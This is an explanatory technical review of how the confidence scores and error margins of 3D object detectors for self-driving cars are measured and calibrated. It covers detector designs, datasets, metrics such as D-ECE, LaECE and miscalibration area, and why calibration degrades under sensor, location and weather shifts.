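# Calibration and uncertainty of 3D object detectors under distribution shift in autonomous driving

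## 3D object detectors, their confidence scores and the shifts they meet

A 3D object detector is the part of a self-driving car's software that finds the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other objects around the car. It is a neural network that takes camera images or readings from LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a list of boxes, ideally one for each object. Every box has a confidence score between 0 and 1, and some detectors also output the expected size of the error in the box's position, size and heading.

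Other parts of the car's software use the detector's confidence scores, so it matters whether they are accurate. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 80% of boxes with scores near 0.8 are correct. Detectors are often poorly calibrated, and their calibration tends to worsen under distribution shift, a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it receives in use, such as a new city, another LiDAR model or heavy snow. Work on the problem is fairly recent. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues wrote in *Can We Trust You?* (2019) that they knew of no earlier study that tried to calibrate an object detector's uncertainties. Several competing correction methods now exist, but researchers still disagree about whether a correction fitted before a shift works after it, and whether better calibration improves a car's driving.

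### From sensor readings to a list of boxes

One full turn of a LiDAR typically yields about 100,000 points. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) note in *nuScenes* that these points locate surfaces accurately but are sparse and usually reach only 50 to 150 metres. Cameras capture edges and colour well but depth poorly. A detector using either input must produce seven numbers for each object (three coordinates for the centre, then length, width, height and heading), a class such as "car", and a confidence score.

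PIXOR (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019) is a LiDAR detector that represents the scene from above as a grid of 10-centimetre cells. The grid covers 70 metres ahead of the car and 40 metres to either side, with 35 layers for height. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the grid, condenses it into a map of 200 by 175 positions. At each position, the network outputs one score and six numbers that encode a box's centre, length, width and heading. PIXOR does not predict the box's vertical position or height, because vehicles stay on the ground. It then drops every position whose score is below a threshold and decodes the rest into boxes.

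The score starts as a logit z, a raw output that can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps z to a value between 0 and 1. This value looks like a probability, but the sigmoid does not guarantee that it is calibrated.

A car covers dozens of positions on PIXOR's map, and many of them produce nearly the same box. Non-maximum suppression removes these near-duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

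SECOND (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) keeps the vertical dimension. It groups the LiDAR points into small 3D cells (voxels) and computes only on the cells that contain points, about 0.5% of the total. It predicts each box as a correction to an anchor, a template box with the average size for that class in the training data. For cars, the anchor is 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide. During training, an anchor counts as an object if it overlaps a labelled car well enough and as background if it overlaps little, while anchors in between are left out.

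Transformer detectors avoid the clean-up step that removes duplicate boxes. Their design comes from DETR, a detector for ordinary 2D images introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). DETR uses a fixed set of object queries, vectors that *MDETR* (2021) describes as slots for the model to fill with objects. Each layer updates every query with information from the image and the other queries, and the network predicts one candidate object from each final vector. In training, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one query, and all unpaired queries must output "no object", so a second query that detects the same car counts as a mistake. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains that the network can learn to remove duplicates because the queries exchange information through self-attention. The network can detect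 at most as many objects as it has queries.

*PETR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to a ring of cameras. For each position in an image, it computes the possible 3D points along the line of sight, encodes their coordinates and adds the encoding to the image features. The queries can then detect objects directly in 3D space. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, train such a detector with 900 queries and add outputs for the variance of each box parameter. They also test a LiDAR version labelled "SECOND", but it combines SECOND's point-cloud encoder with PETR's query decoder and has no anchors, so its results do not describe the original SECOND detector.

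Older 3D detectors are no longer large by current standards. *STELLAR* (2026) describes detectors with up to 500 million parameters, trained on more than 50 million driving examples. It is an open question how far calibration results from the older designs apply at that scale.

### Deciding which boxes are correct

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. Three public datasets supply most of these labels. KITTI, from 2012, is the oldest and smallest. Caesar and colleagues built nuScenes with two identically equipped cars. Waymo Open, described in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), has by far the most labelled boxes of the three, about 12 million in 3D. The LiDAR line counts below come from *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar,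 Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Recorded in | LiDAR lines | Labelled frames | Night and rain | Usual rule for matching a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 64 | 15,000 | neither | overlap of at least 0.7 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 32 | 40,000 | 11.6% night, 19.4% rain | centres within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 64 | 230,000 | both | overlap of at least 0.7 |

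The overlap in the last column is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. A predicted car box of SECOND's anchor size that sits 0.6 metres too far forward but is otherwise perfect has an IoU of 3.3/4.5, or 0.73, with the label, which passes. A pedestrian box 0.6 metres wide with the same error sideways has an IoU of 0. This is why nuScenes instead measures the distance between centres on the ground. Both boxes pass at three of its four thresholds.

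The ranking of detectors can depend on the matching rule. Caesar and colleagues found that a camera detector, MonoDIS, overtook two LiDAR detectors on bicycles when they matched detections by centre distance instead of overlap. In any statement about confidence scores, "correct" therefore means correct under some matching rule.

A box that the rule pairs with a label is a true positive, or matched detection. Each label can be matched only once, so a duplicate box is a false positive, as is a box where there is no labelled object. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Lowering the score threshold keeps more boxes, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.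 In nuScenes, mAP also averages over the four matching distances. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP and half to errors in the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of matched boxes.

None of these measures tests whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Average precision depends only on how the scores rank the boxes. Halving every score of a well-calibrated detector would make its confidence scores badly wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore its leaderboard position, unchanged.

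### Calibration

Calibration is simplest to define for a classifier, a network that only names what is in an image. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with probability p. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right.

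No finite test set has enough answers at exactly 0.8, so in practice one sorts them into M bins by confidence. For each bin B_m one computes the average confidence, conf(B_m), and the share of right answers, acc(B_m). A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and a curve below it means overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by how many of the n answers each bin holds:

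$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers. For 600 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 90% are right. For the other 400, its average confidence is 0.65 and half are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09. A classifier can have a low error and still not be useful. If it gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its error would be zero, but its confidence scores could not be used to tell which answers to doubt.

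Guo and colleagues compared an old 5-layer network design with a 110-layer one on the same images. The 5-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Not every modern design is this overconfident. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer families of image classifiers, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

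For the box itself, calibration applies to the intervals the detector predicts. If a detector gives a 90% interval for each of 100 positions, 90 of those intervals should contain the true position (Feng et al.).

### Why a car needs calibrated numbers

A detector's output usually goes first to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into moving objects. The baseline tracker that Sun and colleagues supply with Waymo Open discards every box with a score under 0.2. It keeps a running score for each track, adding the detection's score when it finds the object again and subtracting 0.3 when it does not, with a minimum of zero. If the detector finds a pedestrian in every other frame, the track's score slowly rises when each detection scores 0.35, but returns to zero after every miss when each scores 0.25, even though the boxes may be the same. If each detection scores 0.15, the tracker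 discards them all.

The variances a detector reports also affect tracking. A Kalman filter, the standard tool for updating a track, combines the position it predicted with the position the detector measured. In the simplest case the measurement's weight is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the detector reports one of 0.2 metres, the measurement gets 86% of the weight. If the detector's true standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the weight should be 50%, and the track will follow the detector's errors too closely.

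The same logic applies when a car combines several sensors. Guo and colleagues argue that if a network cannot confidently predict whether an obstacle is ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. A planner could also leave more room around an object whose position is uncertain. These are good reasons to want calibration, but they do not establish how much a real system gains from it.

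### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty in a detector's predictions comes from noise or gaps in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A car 70 metres away may return five LiDAR points, all from its rear bumper, which do not determine the car's length. A horse-drawn carriage ten metres ahead may return thousands of clean points, yet a detector trained without examples of such carriages has little basis for its box or its score. More training examples would help with the carriage but not much with the distant car.

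The distinction matters because common methods estimate different kinds of uncertainty. A detector with extra outputs for variance learns how large its errors tend to be on the training data, while Feng and colleagues associate ensembles, which compare the outputs of several networks, with uncertainty in the model. Real cases involve both kinds. Fog, for example, removes lidar points and also produces patterns that are missing from the training data of a detector trained in a sunny city.

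### What changes between training and use

Whether a condition counts as a shift depends on the training data. Rain is a shift for a detector trained on KITTI, but not for one trained on nuScenes, where a fifth of the frames contain rain.

The sensor may change, since LiDAR models differ in their number of laser lines and field of view, and carmakers mount them at different heights and angles. Eskandar and colleagues isolated the effect of resolution by removing lines from KITTI's 64-line scans and changing nothing else. The detector SECOND, trained on all 64 lines, reached an average precision on cars of 73.5 with 32 lines and 50.7 with 16.

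Detectors can lose accuracy when the location changes. The same group trained SECOND on American cars from Waymo Open, where it scored 57.4, and tested it on German cars from KITTI, where it scored 16.4. Changing the anchor size without retraining raised the KITTI score to 66.8, so most of the loss came from boxes of the wrong size. They chose the new anchor size using KITTI's labels, so the result explains the loss more than it offers a fix. Accuracy can also drop between places in the same country. Sun and colleagues tested pedestrian detection in San Francisco, using a version of average precision that also rewards correct headings. A detector trained in that city scored 47.6, and one trained in Phoenix and suburban Mountain View scored 29.7. However, the suburban data had only about a tenth as many pedestrians, which accounts for part of the gap.

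Weather and light may change. The nine detectors that Eskandar and colleagues trained on clear-weather Waymo data scored 19 to 54 on cars and 6 to 31 on pedestrians when tested on recordings from rainy Kirkland, Washington.

All of these figures measure accuracy. A detector that makes more mistakes in the rain could still be calibrated if its scores fell and its error margins widened to match.

Sensors also fail. A camera may drop out, a frame may freeze, or a knock may turn the LiDAR a degree or two out of line with the cameras. Such faults are rare in public recordings, so researchers simulate them. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies ten artificial corruptions to nuScenes at three severities each. Fog cuts visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, and another corruption leaves 16, 8 or 4 of the 32 LiDAR beams. The rest cover snow, darkness, glare, motion blur, missing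 points, missing cameras, and sensors misaligned in time or space. Because the scenes and labels stay the same, any change in a detector's output is due to the corruption. However, simulated snow may differ from real snow, so a method that copes with the simulation may still fail in a blizzard.

Finally, detectors encounter unfamiliar objects. The nuScenes annotators labelled 23 categories, the most common about 10,000 times as often as the rarest, but the detection task uses only 10 classes. A detector trained for that task has no class for an animal on the road, so it can miss the animal or report it as something else, with a confidence score.

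## How calibration is measured for a detector

A classifier gives one answer for each image, but a detector can report any number of boxes in a scene and gives no score to an object it misses. There is also no sensible way to count the places where a detector correctly reported nothing. Lane (2025) illustrates this in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* by asking how many non-objects an empty image contains. The review covers 82 major metrics, most of them for classifiers. The few for detectors differ in which boxes they count and in what a confidence score should mean, so the same detector can look well calibrated under one metric and badly calibrated under another.

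### Comparing scores with precision

The usual approach replaces accuracy with precision. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, take this approach and count a box as correct only if its class is also right. They rule out recall because a missed object has no score to compare with anything. Their detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) makes the same substitution in the binned formula for classifiers, where n is now the number of reported boxes:

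$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{prec}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes. Sixty have a score of 0.9, and 48 of them are correct, a precision of 0.8. The other 40 have a score of 0.4, and 8 are correct, a precision of 0.2. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

The measured calibration error depends heavily on the matching rule. Küppers and colleagues tested a 2D detector, Faster R-CNN, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Its D-ECE was 19% when a box needed an overlap (IoU) of 0.6 with the label to count as correct, and 32% when it needed 0.75. The boxes and scores were the same both times, but the stricter rule counted fewer boxes as correct, which made the scores more overconfident.

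Pooling all boxes can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose that of the 60 boxes with a score of 0.9, 30 are near the middle of the image, where 29 are correct, and 30 are near the edges, where 19 are correct. The scores are a little too low in the middle and much too high at the edges. The average gap over the two regions is 0.17, but the pooled gap is 0.10. Küppers and colleagues therefore defined further versions of D-ECE. The location version sorts boxes by score and by the x and y coordinates of their centre, the size version sorts them by score, width and height, and the full version uses all five properties. They found that the error of another detector, R-FCN, grew towards the image edges, where pedestrians about to step into the road often appear.

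Sorting boxes into finer bins requires far more data. Five bins for each of five properties make 3,125 bins, many of them nearly empty. Küppers and colleagues left out bins with fewer than eight boxes, but Lane notes that this discards much of the data and biases the result. The plain D-ECE can also have too few boxes per bin, though the problem is milder. If a rare class has 50 boxes spread evenly over 25 bins, each bin holds two. If each box has a 0.5 probability of being correct, the precision in a bin is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the expected gap is 0.25 even for a perfectly calibrated detector.

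In *Beyond Classification*, Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023) estimate calibration error without bins. They compare each box's score with a weighted average of how correct the other boxes are, giving the most weight to boxes with similar scores. Their estimate approaches the true calibration error as the data grow, which binned estimates often fail to do. It still needs a reasonable number of boxes near each score.

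### Low-score boxes and missed objects

Detectors usually produce many boxes with low scores, and evaluations drop those below a threshold. In the example, dropping every box under 0.5 lowers the D-ECE from 0.14 to 0.10, even though the detector has not improved and eight objects it had found are now missed.

Adding useless boxes lowers the error too. A hundred extra boxes that have a score of 0 and match nothing are perfectly calibrated, and they would halve the D-ECE to 0.07. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania demonstrated this with real detectors in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. COCO evaluations conventionally keep up to 100 boxes per image, although the average image contains 7.3 objects. Filling the unused places with one-pixel dummy boxes that had a score of 0 lowered the calibration error and left average precision unchanged.

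Most earlier studies of 2D detectors dropped boxes with confidence scores below 0.30 when measuring calibration but kept the 100 highest-scoring boxes when measuring average precision. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) objects that the two metrics are then computed on different sets of boxes. It also objects to using one threshold for every detector, because score distributions differ between detectors. Of the five detectors compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70.

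Their alternative is to choose a threshold for each detector and class on validation data. The best threshold is the one that minimises the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+\sum_{i\in TP}(1-\mathrm{IoU}_i)}{N_{FP}+N_{FN}+N_{TP}}$$

Here N_TP, N_FP and N_FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and missed objects. A low threshold adds false positives and a high one adds missed objects, so the error is lowest in between. Oksuz and colleagues found the minimum at a threshold near 0.30 for one detector and near 0.70 for another, and at those thresholds both detectors reported about six boxes per image. Choosing each detector's threshold to minimize this error is close to how engineers would set it up, and seems a better basis for comparison than a fixed threshold.

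A good threshold still leaves the missed objects out of D-ECE. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, treat a miss as a box with a score of 0 that should have had a score of 1. Their quadratic global calibration score (QGC) adds up squared errors, where p is a box's score:

$$\mathrm{QGC}=\sum_{TP}(1-p)^2+\sum_{FP}p^2+N_{FN}$$

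If the scene in the example contains 70 labelled objects, the detector has found 56 and missed 14. The boxes contribute 18.2 and the missed objects 14, so the total score is 32.2 (lower is better). Dropping the 40 boxes with a score of 0.4 improves D-ECE but leaves the total at 32.2, because the eight objects lost with them now count as missed. If those 40 boxes had had a calibrated score of 0.2, the total would have been 30.6, and dropping them would have raised it to 32.2.

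Conde and colleagues propose two other scores. One replaces the squared error with a spherical scoring rule and behaves much like QGC. The other, the expected global calibration error, adds missed objects to the highest bin of D-ECE as if they were false positives with a score of 1. Its formula weights that bin by the number of boxes reported there, so misses don't increase the error of a detector that reports no boxes in that bin.

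Including missed objects captures more of a detector's errors, but it combines poor calibration and missed detections in one measure. A detector that misses distant objects will have a poor QGC even if the scores it reports are well calibrated, and adjusting those scores cannot remove the part that comes from missed objects. Reporting D-ECE alongside the number of missed objects would separate the two problems.

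### What a score should mean

D-ECE treats a box that barely passes the matching rule the same as a perfect one. Two detectors with equal precision can place their boxes very differently, and Oksuz and colleagues wanted the score to show this. Their localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) compares the mean score in each bin with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. They compute it for each of K classes and take the average, so that common classes do not dominate:

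$$\mathrm{LaECE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m^c|}{n^c}\,\bigl|\mathrm{prec}(B_m^c)\times\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}(B_m^c)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m^c)\bigr|$$

They point out that many recent detectors already combine a class probability with a predicted overlap to form the score, which suits this definition.

Under LaECE with a minimum overlap of 0.5, a box that overlaps a car by 0.48 is a false positive, and its ideal score is 0. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that a score of 0.48 would be more useful to the rest of the system than one that implies there is no car. Their version, LaECE₀, removes the minimum, so the score should equal the expected overlap. A companion measure, LaACE₀, averages the absolute difference between score and overlap over all boxes, without using bins.

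In 3D, where a small position error can leave a pedestrian's box with no overlap at all, Beemelmanns and colleagues use distance in both of their metrics. Their D-ECE follows the centre-distance matching of nuScenes. Their LaECE gives a matched box whose centre is d metres from the label's centre a placement quality of

$$q=1-\frac{\min(d,\,2\text{ m})}{2\text{ m}}$$

and gives a false positive a quality of 0. The mean score in each bin should equal the mean quality. If every correct box in the 100-box example is 0.5 metres off, its quality is 0.75. The mean quality is 0.6 for the boxes with a score of 0.9 and 0.15 for those with a score of 0.4. The placement-aware error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.28, twice the D-ECE.

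The ideal score differs between these definitions. The table gives it for the 60 boxes currently scored 0.9. Of these, 12 match nothing and 48 are 0.5 metres off but otherwise perfect. The error is lengthwise for the cars, which are 3.9 metres long (an overlap of 0.77), and sideways for the pedestrians, which are 0.6 metres wide (an overlap of 0.09).

| Metric | The score should equal | Cars | Pedestrians |
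|---|---|---|---|
| D-ECE, overlap at least 0.5 | precision | 0.80 | 0 |
| LaECE, overlap at least 0.5 | precision × mean overlap | 0.62 | 0 |
| LaECE₀ | mean overlap, with no minimum | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| D-ECE, centres within 2 m | precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LaECE, centres within 2 m | mean placement quality | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Popordanoska and colleagues describe most of these choices with one definition. A similarity function compares a box with its label, and a link function turns the similarity into a degree of correctness between 0 and 1. The detector is calibrated if, for every score s, boxes with that score have an average correctness of s. A link that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold gives D-ECE, and one that leaves the overlap unchanged gives the overlap-based target. The definition clarifies the dispute but does not determine which functions to use.

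Precision gives the score the plainest meaning, since a score of 0.8 is then the probability that the box corresponds to a real object. It also suits detectors that predict error margins, because these already estimate how far off the box may be. A score that also reflects box placement would mix that estimate with the probability that the object exists. The case for overlap is strongest for ordinary 2D detectors, which predict no error margins and can indicate poor localisation only through the score.

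The argument for judging detections by distance instead of overlap rests on small objects. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied people in infrared drone images, some only 4 pixels wide. If a box is the right size for a 4 × 12 pixel person but is off by 2 pixels horizontally and 1 vertically, its overlap (IoU) with that person is only 0.30. Their distance-based measure gives the same box 0.87. For boxes of equal size, this measure is e^(−d/15.6), where d is the distance between their centres in pixels. Among boxes with an IoU under 0.5 and no other labelled person to confuse them with, 84% scored above 0.5 on the distance-based measure.

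Distance-based measures can also be too lenient. By the same formula, a box 10 pixels to the side of a person 4 pixels wide scores 0.53, although the two boxes do not touch. The 2-metre rule in nuScenes accepts a pedestrian box that is 1.5 metres from the pedestrian, an error that could place someone on the kerb in the road. Centre distance ignores size and heading, so a car box with the right centre but turned by 90 degrees has a placement quality of 1.

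Popordanoska and colleagues averaged D-ECE over ten overlap thresholds, but Kuzucu and colleagues showed that averaging over matching rules can give different confidence scores the same error. A box with an overlap of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If its score is p, its error is 1 − p at the first threshold and p at the second, so the average is 0.5 whatever the score. Similarly, if a group of boxes has a precision of 0.8 under one rule and 0.5 under another, every score between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same average error.

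Improving a detector's calibration on one metric can worsen it on another. On COCO, Kuzucu and colleagues started with a detector that had a D-ECE of 12.8% and a LaECE of 13.2%. Fitting a correction to its scores for D-ECE lowered D-ECE to 1.3% but raised LaECE to 15.7%. Fitting the same type of correction for LaECE lowered LaECE to 8.9% but D-ECE only to 10.2%. The choice of metric can also change which detector ranks as better calibrated. Beemelmanns and colleagues' uncorrected camera detector had a lower D-ECE than their LiDAR detector (8.6% against 15.5%) but a much higher LaECE (27.2% against 17.4%), probably because distance is hard to estimate from camera images.

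### Error margins

Some detectors have a variance head, a set of extra outputs that predict the expected squared error of each box parameter. The detector outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each parameter. If the true value is y, the standardised residual is r = (y − μ)/σ, the error in units of the predicted standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution and σ is right, 90% of residuals lie between −1.645 and 1.645.

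Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. The miscalibration area (MCA) compares the observed coverage C(p) with the nominal level p at every level from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{MCA}=\int_0^1\bigl|C(p)-p\bigr|\,dp$$

If the true errors are normally distributed with twice the stated standard deviation, the 90% intervals contain 59% of the true values, the 50% intervals contain 26%, and the MCA is 0.20. The MCA is also 0.20 if the true errors are half as large as stated, so it does not show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. Errors about 17% larger than stated give an MCA of 0.05.

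Opposite errors can cancel here as well. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one for half the boxes and half the stated one for the rest, the MCA is about 0.05, although it would be 0.20 for either half alone. Variance calibration is a stricter test. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, describe it as requiring that boxes with the same stated variance have a mean squared error equal to that variance. To check this, one sorts the boxes into bins by stated variance, which exposes the cancellation if the two halves state different variances.

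Box errors may not follow a normal distribution. The same study found that the box errors of a Faster R-CNN on COCO had far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and that a Cauchy distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted them better. In such a case, no single rescaling of σ makes the intervals correct at every confidence level. This matters for a Kalman filter, which takes a mean and a variance as input.

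MCA treats each parameter separately. To test the three coordinates of the centre together, Beemelmanns and colleagues use the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$M^2=(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where Σ is the stated covariance matrix. If the detector treats the coordinates as independent, this is the sum of the three squared residuals. Errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres with stated standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 metres give 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25. Over many boxes, realistic margins produce distances that follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 3. The benchmark reports the largest gap between the observed and the theoretical cumulative distribution (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) on a scale from 0 to 100. It leaves out the usual p-value, which proved too sensitive. With enough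 data, such a test rejects any real detector.

Beemelmanns and colleagues conclude that MCA is a reliable stand-in for this test because the two behave similarly across methods, but their figures include an exception. For the LiDAR detector, the variance head and a simple rule that predicts variance from an object's distance had almost the same MCA for the centre (4.7%), but the statistic was 13 for the variance head and 19 for the rule. MCA is probably good enough for a rough ranking, though close results warrant the joint test.

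A more serious limitation is that both measures use only matched detections. In the 100-box example, they cover 56 boxes and leave out the 44 false positives and 14 missed objects. If a detector places a car 2.5 metres from its true position and predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the error is five times the predicted standard deviation. Under a 2-metre matching rule, the box is a false positive, so the MCA excludes this error.

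Scoring only matched boxes can also make correct uncertainty estimates look too wide. Suppose a camera detector correctly estimates a standard deviation of 2 metres for the position of distant cars. Every matched box is within 2 metres of its label, so the interval that should contain 68% of the true values contains all of them. Under distribution shift, MCA can stay low even when the detector misses most objects, for example if snow hides the difficult ones and leaves the easy ones, so MCA needs to be read alongside recall.

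### Proper scoring rules

As with a classifier, giving every box a constant score equal to the overall precision (0.56 in the 100-box example) would bring the D-ECE to 0 without being useful. A proper scoring rule is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. It guards against uninformative constant scores because it also favours forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones.

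The best-known rule is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a correct box, 0 for a wrong one). The constant score of 0.56 gives 0.246. The original scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.182, which is better despite their worse calibration. Calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.160. The difference between 0.182 and 0.160 is the average squared calibration gap of the original scores.

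The absolute difference does not have this property. If a box is correct with probability 0.8, the expected absolute error of a score p is 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1. This affects LaACE₀ and the distance-based LaACE that Beemelmanns and colleagues also implement. With the placement qualities of the 100-box example, the calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.15 give a LaACE of 0.24. Scores of 0.75 and 0 give only 0.15, although they are overconfident for the first group and underconfident for the second. LaACE₀ reaches its minimum when each score equals its own box's overlap, as Kuzucu and colleagues state, but a detector cannot predict each overlap exactly. When the overlap is uncertain, the expected error is lowest at the median outcome rather than the mean.

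For error margins, the standard proper rule is the negative log-likelihood. For a normal distribution it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2+\log 2\pi\right]$$

The first term grows when the margin is too narrow, and the second grows when it is too wide. Two detectors with typical errors of 0.2 and 0.5 metres can both have an MCA of 0 if their stated uncertainties match those errors, but the more accurate one scores 0.92 better per parameter on log-likelihood. The rule is sensitive to outliers, since one error of five standard deviations adds 12.5.

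Scoring rules measure accuracy as well as calibration, so an improvement can come from a change in either. This is one reason to report scoring rules together with D-ECE and MCA.

### Imprecise labels

All of these metrics treat a human annotator's box as the truth. They measure the disagreement between the detector and the annotator, which includes the annotator's error. When a distant car has only a few LiDAR points, the annotator has little more information than the detector.

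If the detector's position error and the label's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. A detector that correctly predicts a standard deviation of 0.10 metres for its own error would cover only 76% of labels with its 90% intervals, and its MCA would be 0.11. A detector trained on equally noisy labels would tend to predict 0.14 metres and appear calibrated. But its intervals would be too wide for the car's true position, and a tracker using them would give the detector's measurements too little weight.

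Systematic errors are harder to find. If annotators always draw boxes slightly too long, a detector trained on their labels will do the same, and a test on the same dataset won't reveal the error. On a dataset whose annotators draw boxes differently, the discrepancy would appear as a calibration failure, even if the detector were no worse. Labels also affect confidence scores, because a correct detection counts as a false positive if the annotators overlooked the object.

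Simulated corruptions keep the original labels, which avoids a change of annotators. However, these labels still include objects that the simulated fog hides completely. Those objects count as missed, which lowers recall but does not affect D-ECE or MCA.

### The nuScenes uncertainty benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Beemelmanns and colleagues combines these metrics for 3D detectors. It extends the official nuScenes evaluation software so that each box can include variances for its centre and size, as well as a concentration value for its heading (higher means less uncertainty).

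The benchmark trains detectors on the nuScenes training set and splits the validation set sequentially, with 40% as calibration data for fitting corrections and 60% for testing them. For simulated shifts, it fits the corrections on clean calibration data and tests them on every corruption and severity in MultiCorrupt. For a change of location, it trains and calibrates on scenes from Boston and tests on scenes from Singapore.

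D-ECE and LaECE use 25 score bins. The MCA for the centre is the average over its three coordinates, the MCA for size is the average over length, width and height, and heading has its own value. The benchmark computes every metric for each of the ten classes and averages the results, so traffic cones count as much as cars. Failures on rare classes therefore stay visible in the average, but so does the noise from classes with few boxes, whose binned errors are the noisiest.

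The benchmark computes D-ECE at twelve score thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.60 in steps of 0.05, and reports the mean. It stops at 0.60 because some rare classes have no boxes above that score. In the 100-box example, the first eight thresholds keep all the boxes and give a D-ECE of 0.14, while the last four keep only the higher-scoring group and give 0.10, for a mean of 0.127. Kuzucu and colleagues objected in part to relying on one arbitrary cut-off, and averaging reduces that dependence. However, the benchmark does not follow their recommendation to choose a threshold for each detector, and the error at the single threshold a car uses may differ noticeably from the reported mean.

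Beemelmanns and colleagues fit the corrections for confidence scores by minimising the negative log-likelihood, but they fit those for error margins by minimising MCA itself. This gives the corrected margins an advantage on that metric over a variance head trained with a different loss, so part of any gap between them on this benchmark may come from what each was fitted to minimise.

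## Why calibration fails on a new sensor, in a new place or in bad weather

After training, a detector converts sensor readings into confidence scores and error margins in a fixed way. How often detections with a given score are correct also depends on how many real objects the car encounters, how clearly the sensor records them and how many other things resemble them. A shift can change any of these without changing the scores.

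### Precision as a ratio

Let N_T and N_F be the numbers of correct and false boxes that a detector reports, and let f_T(s) and f_F(s) be the shares of each group with a score near s. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of correct to false boxes at that score is

$$r(s)=\frac{N_T}{N_F}\times\frac{f_T(s)}{f_F(s)}$$

and the precision is r/(1 + r). Suppose a detector reports one correct box for every four false ones, and a score near 0.8 is 16 times as common among the correct boxes. The ratio at 0.8 is then 1/4 × 16, or 4:1, and the precision is 0.8, so the detector is calibrated at that score.

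When a detector is calibrated, boxes scoring near 0.8 include four correct ones for every false one. In a district with half as many real objects and the same number of false boxes, that ratio falls to 2:1. The precision of these boxes drops from 0.8 to 0.67, but their score is still 0.8. Heavy snow could have the same effect by doubling the share of false boxes that score near 0.8, or by halving the share of correct boxes that do.

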